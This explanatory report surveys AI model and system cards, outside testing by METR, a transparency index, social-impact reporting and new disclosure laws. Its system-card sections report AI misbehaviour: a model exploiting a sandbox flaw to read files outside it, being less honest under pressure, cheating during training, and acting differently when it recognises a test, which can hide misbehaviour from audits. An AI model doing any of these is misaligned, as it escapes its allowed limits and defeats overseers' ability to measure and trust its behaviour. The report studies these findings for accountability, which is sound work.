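Most developers described how they had trained the model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed. An automated topic analysis found results in only 26.9% of the cards' evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. These results were mostly averages over a whole test, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to move away from.

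About 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that write part of the card automatically, which suggests that developers document more when it takes no effort.

The researchers also tested whether adding a detailed card increases a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no description, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the control group. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

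The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the batches went up only a week apart, so the holiday fell in the three weeks after each. With so few models, a single model that happened to become popular could also have produced much of the 29%. The experiment leaves it unclear whether writing a card brings any reward.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found better documentation in a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% listed uses the model wasn't suitable for. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the first covered every card on the site and the second covered a selection.

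### From model card to system card

A chatbot combines a model with standing instructions, filters, tools and monitoring, and AI companies adopted the term "system card" for documents that cover all of these. OpenAI published a short model card for GPT-3 in 2020 and a system card of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has more than 200 pages.

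The contents of the cards also changed. The makers of a smile detector can list the people and conditions that matter because it has only a few intended uses. A general-purpose model has too many uses for such a list, so system cards mostly cover what could go badly wrong, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or acting against its user's wishes.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, is a good example. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews most major system cards, goes through it section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic first summarises the training, then reports tests of dangerous abilities in biology and AI research. The next chapters cover cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's safety as an agent. The alignment chapter (on whether the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend) covers cheating during training, escapes from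 test environments and honesty. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

In one biology exercise, teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report had so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the company's second biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons.

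Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but complains that Anthropic didn't make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious weakness, because a test can't constrain a company that sets the threshold only after seeing the results.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a second threshold, for speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development as evidence that the risk was still limited. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, the outside tester METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range doesn't rule out a doubling, so the decision depended heavily on Anthropic's own judgement.

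Anthropic publishes unflattering results about its own models. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. An outside partner also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. When tested as an agent without the public version's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. These admissions are more credible than good scores because Anthropic had little reason to invent them.

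Cards from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own tasks and its own definition of misbehaviour. For example, OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is useful to someone choosing between the two OpenAI models, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

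### Outside testers and their terms

System cards often include results from outside testers. METR has tested each of the recent Mythos models, and its evidence has varied a good deal.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't determine the upper limit of its abilities. This is a common problem for outside testers. Completing a hard task shows that a model is at least that capable, but a company deciding whether a release is safe needs to know what the model can't do.

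For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own on the model, with the model's reasoning visible. As with Mythos 5.2, the work was unpaid and Anthropic could edit the summary.

METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based the first judgement mostly on what Anthropic had told it and on one of its own tests, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In a later report METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", so customers may have received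 a slightly different one.

Some of METR's conclusions in a system card depend on the company's own figures rather than METR's own measurements, so an error in those figures could carry over into METR's judgement. METR is open about this and refers readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

The company also decides who gets to test a model, so a government tester can't promise the public that it will examine every important one. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after an incident during testing, but eWeek found no clear explanation for why the two models were treated differently. The Mythos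 5.2 card again includes testing by the institute.

### What the Mythos 5.2 card leaves out

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the conversations in Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test in a way that influenced a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

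cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations that it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the audit's conversations, the audit will find misbehaviour in about 1.1% of them, little more than half the true rate. If recognising a test makes no difference, 1.1% is the right figure. Readers can't tell from the 43% alone which is closer to the truth.

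Some outsiders now review the cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers examined how far readers could verify the contents. They did not test the models, so such a review can identify a poorly described test but can't detect a wrong result in a well-described one.

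### Late and missing cards in 2025

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. A Google product manager told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the public began using the model. Critics complained that it had little detail on safety tests.

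In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI wouldn't publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because a model weaker than one the company has already documented is less likely to introduce new dangers. But without test results, outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4.1 needed no card. Google's explanation is weaker, because people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro and faced the same risks whether or not Google called it experimental.

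### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

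| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined since 2024, but only nine of the 100 indicators they used in 2025 were unchanged. Another 55 were new and 36 were adapted from older ones. Stanford HAI mentions the new criteria in its announcement but still presents the lower scores as a decline.

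The questions about capabilities show how much this could matter. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies earned 62% of the available points for disclosing capabilities, and any clear description of several abilities was enough for one of those points. The 2025 edition instead required a list of the abilities the company had specifically trained the model for, and the average for the whole category was 40%.

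The method of collecting information also changed. In 2024 every company in the index prepared its own report, sometimes publishing facts for the first time. In 2025 six of the 13 companies did not, so the researchers had to search for public information about them.

Some of the decline is still real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which is probably too much for the new questions alone to explain. The falls for Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6) are too small to show that those companies became more secretive.

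IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM also published the cost of its model, about $10 million. A company can therefore disclose this much, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and its Granite model was not competing with the most expensive ones.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers couldn't judge how much contamination had raised any of the scores. Many companies also gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests.

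A high score on the index means a company has published a lot of information, whether or not the information is right. The researchers check that a disclosure exists and is specific enough, but they don't repeat the company's measurements. In 2025 a company could earn some points by explaining that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it.

### Who reports on social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that makers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant that the source reported nothing on the subject, and 3 meant that it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Makers' reports averaged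 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

This gap exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects, so nearly all of those studies had something to report. But the researchers included makers' reports whether or not they covered the subject. If 25 of 100 companies describe their bias tests in full and score 3, and the other 75 don't mention bias and score 0, the companies' average is 0.75, even though every reported test scored 3. The comparison is good evidence that makers often leave these subjects out, but weak evidence that the tests they do report are worse.

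Changes within one company are easier to interpret. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. A developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided reporting anything that might make them look bad.

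Outsiders with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the maker knows how much energy the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Just 8% of makers' reports covered that labour. Another developer said that companies often ran such evaluations only if they helped sell the product "or if regulation forces us".

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have since made some documentation compulsory.

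| Law | In force | What companies must produce | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model | Regulators can demand information and test the model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days | No compulsory outside test |
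| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | No compulsory outside test |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Requirements similar to New York's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for the documentation. A company fills in details such as the model's size, the origin of its training data and the energy used in training. The form resembles a model card, but the company doesn't have to publish it. The regulator can ask to see it, and customers who build products on the model get part of the information.

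Signing the code is voluntary, though the duties in the AI Act apply either way. For the most capable models, the code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on their index. That doesn't show that the code made them more open, since companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

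SB 53 would have settled part of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, because it defines "frontier model" in law instead of leaving the definition to each company. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the maker calls a release experimental. But a very capable model trained more efficiently could fall below that threshold.

Under SB 53, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, so the state can punish a company that lies, but only if someone discovers the lie, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests. New York's law likewise requires companies to make claims without requiring an outsider to check them.

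The EU and Illinois go further. European regulators can test a model but don't have to test every release. Illinois requires audits, and their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test promised in its safety framework without noticing that one of the results was wrong. To find that kind of error, the auditor would need access to the raw results or the model itself.
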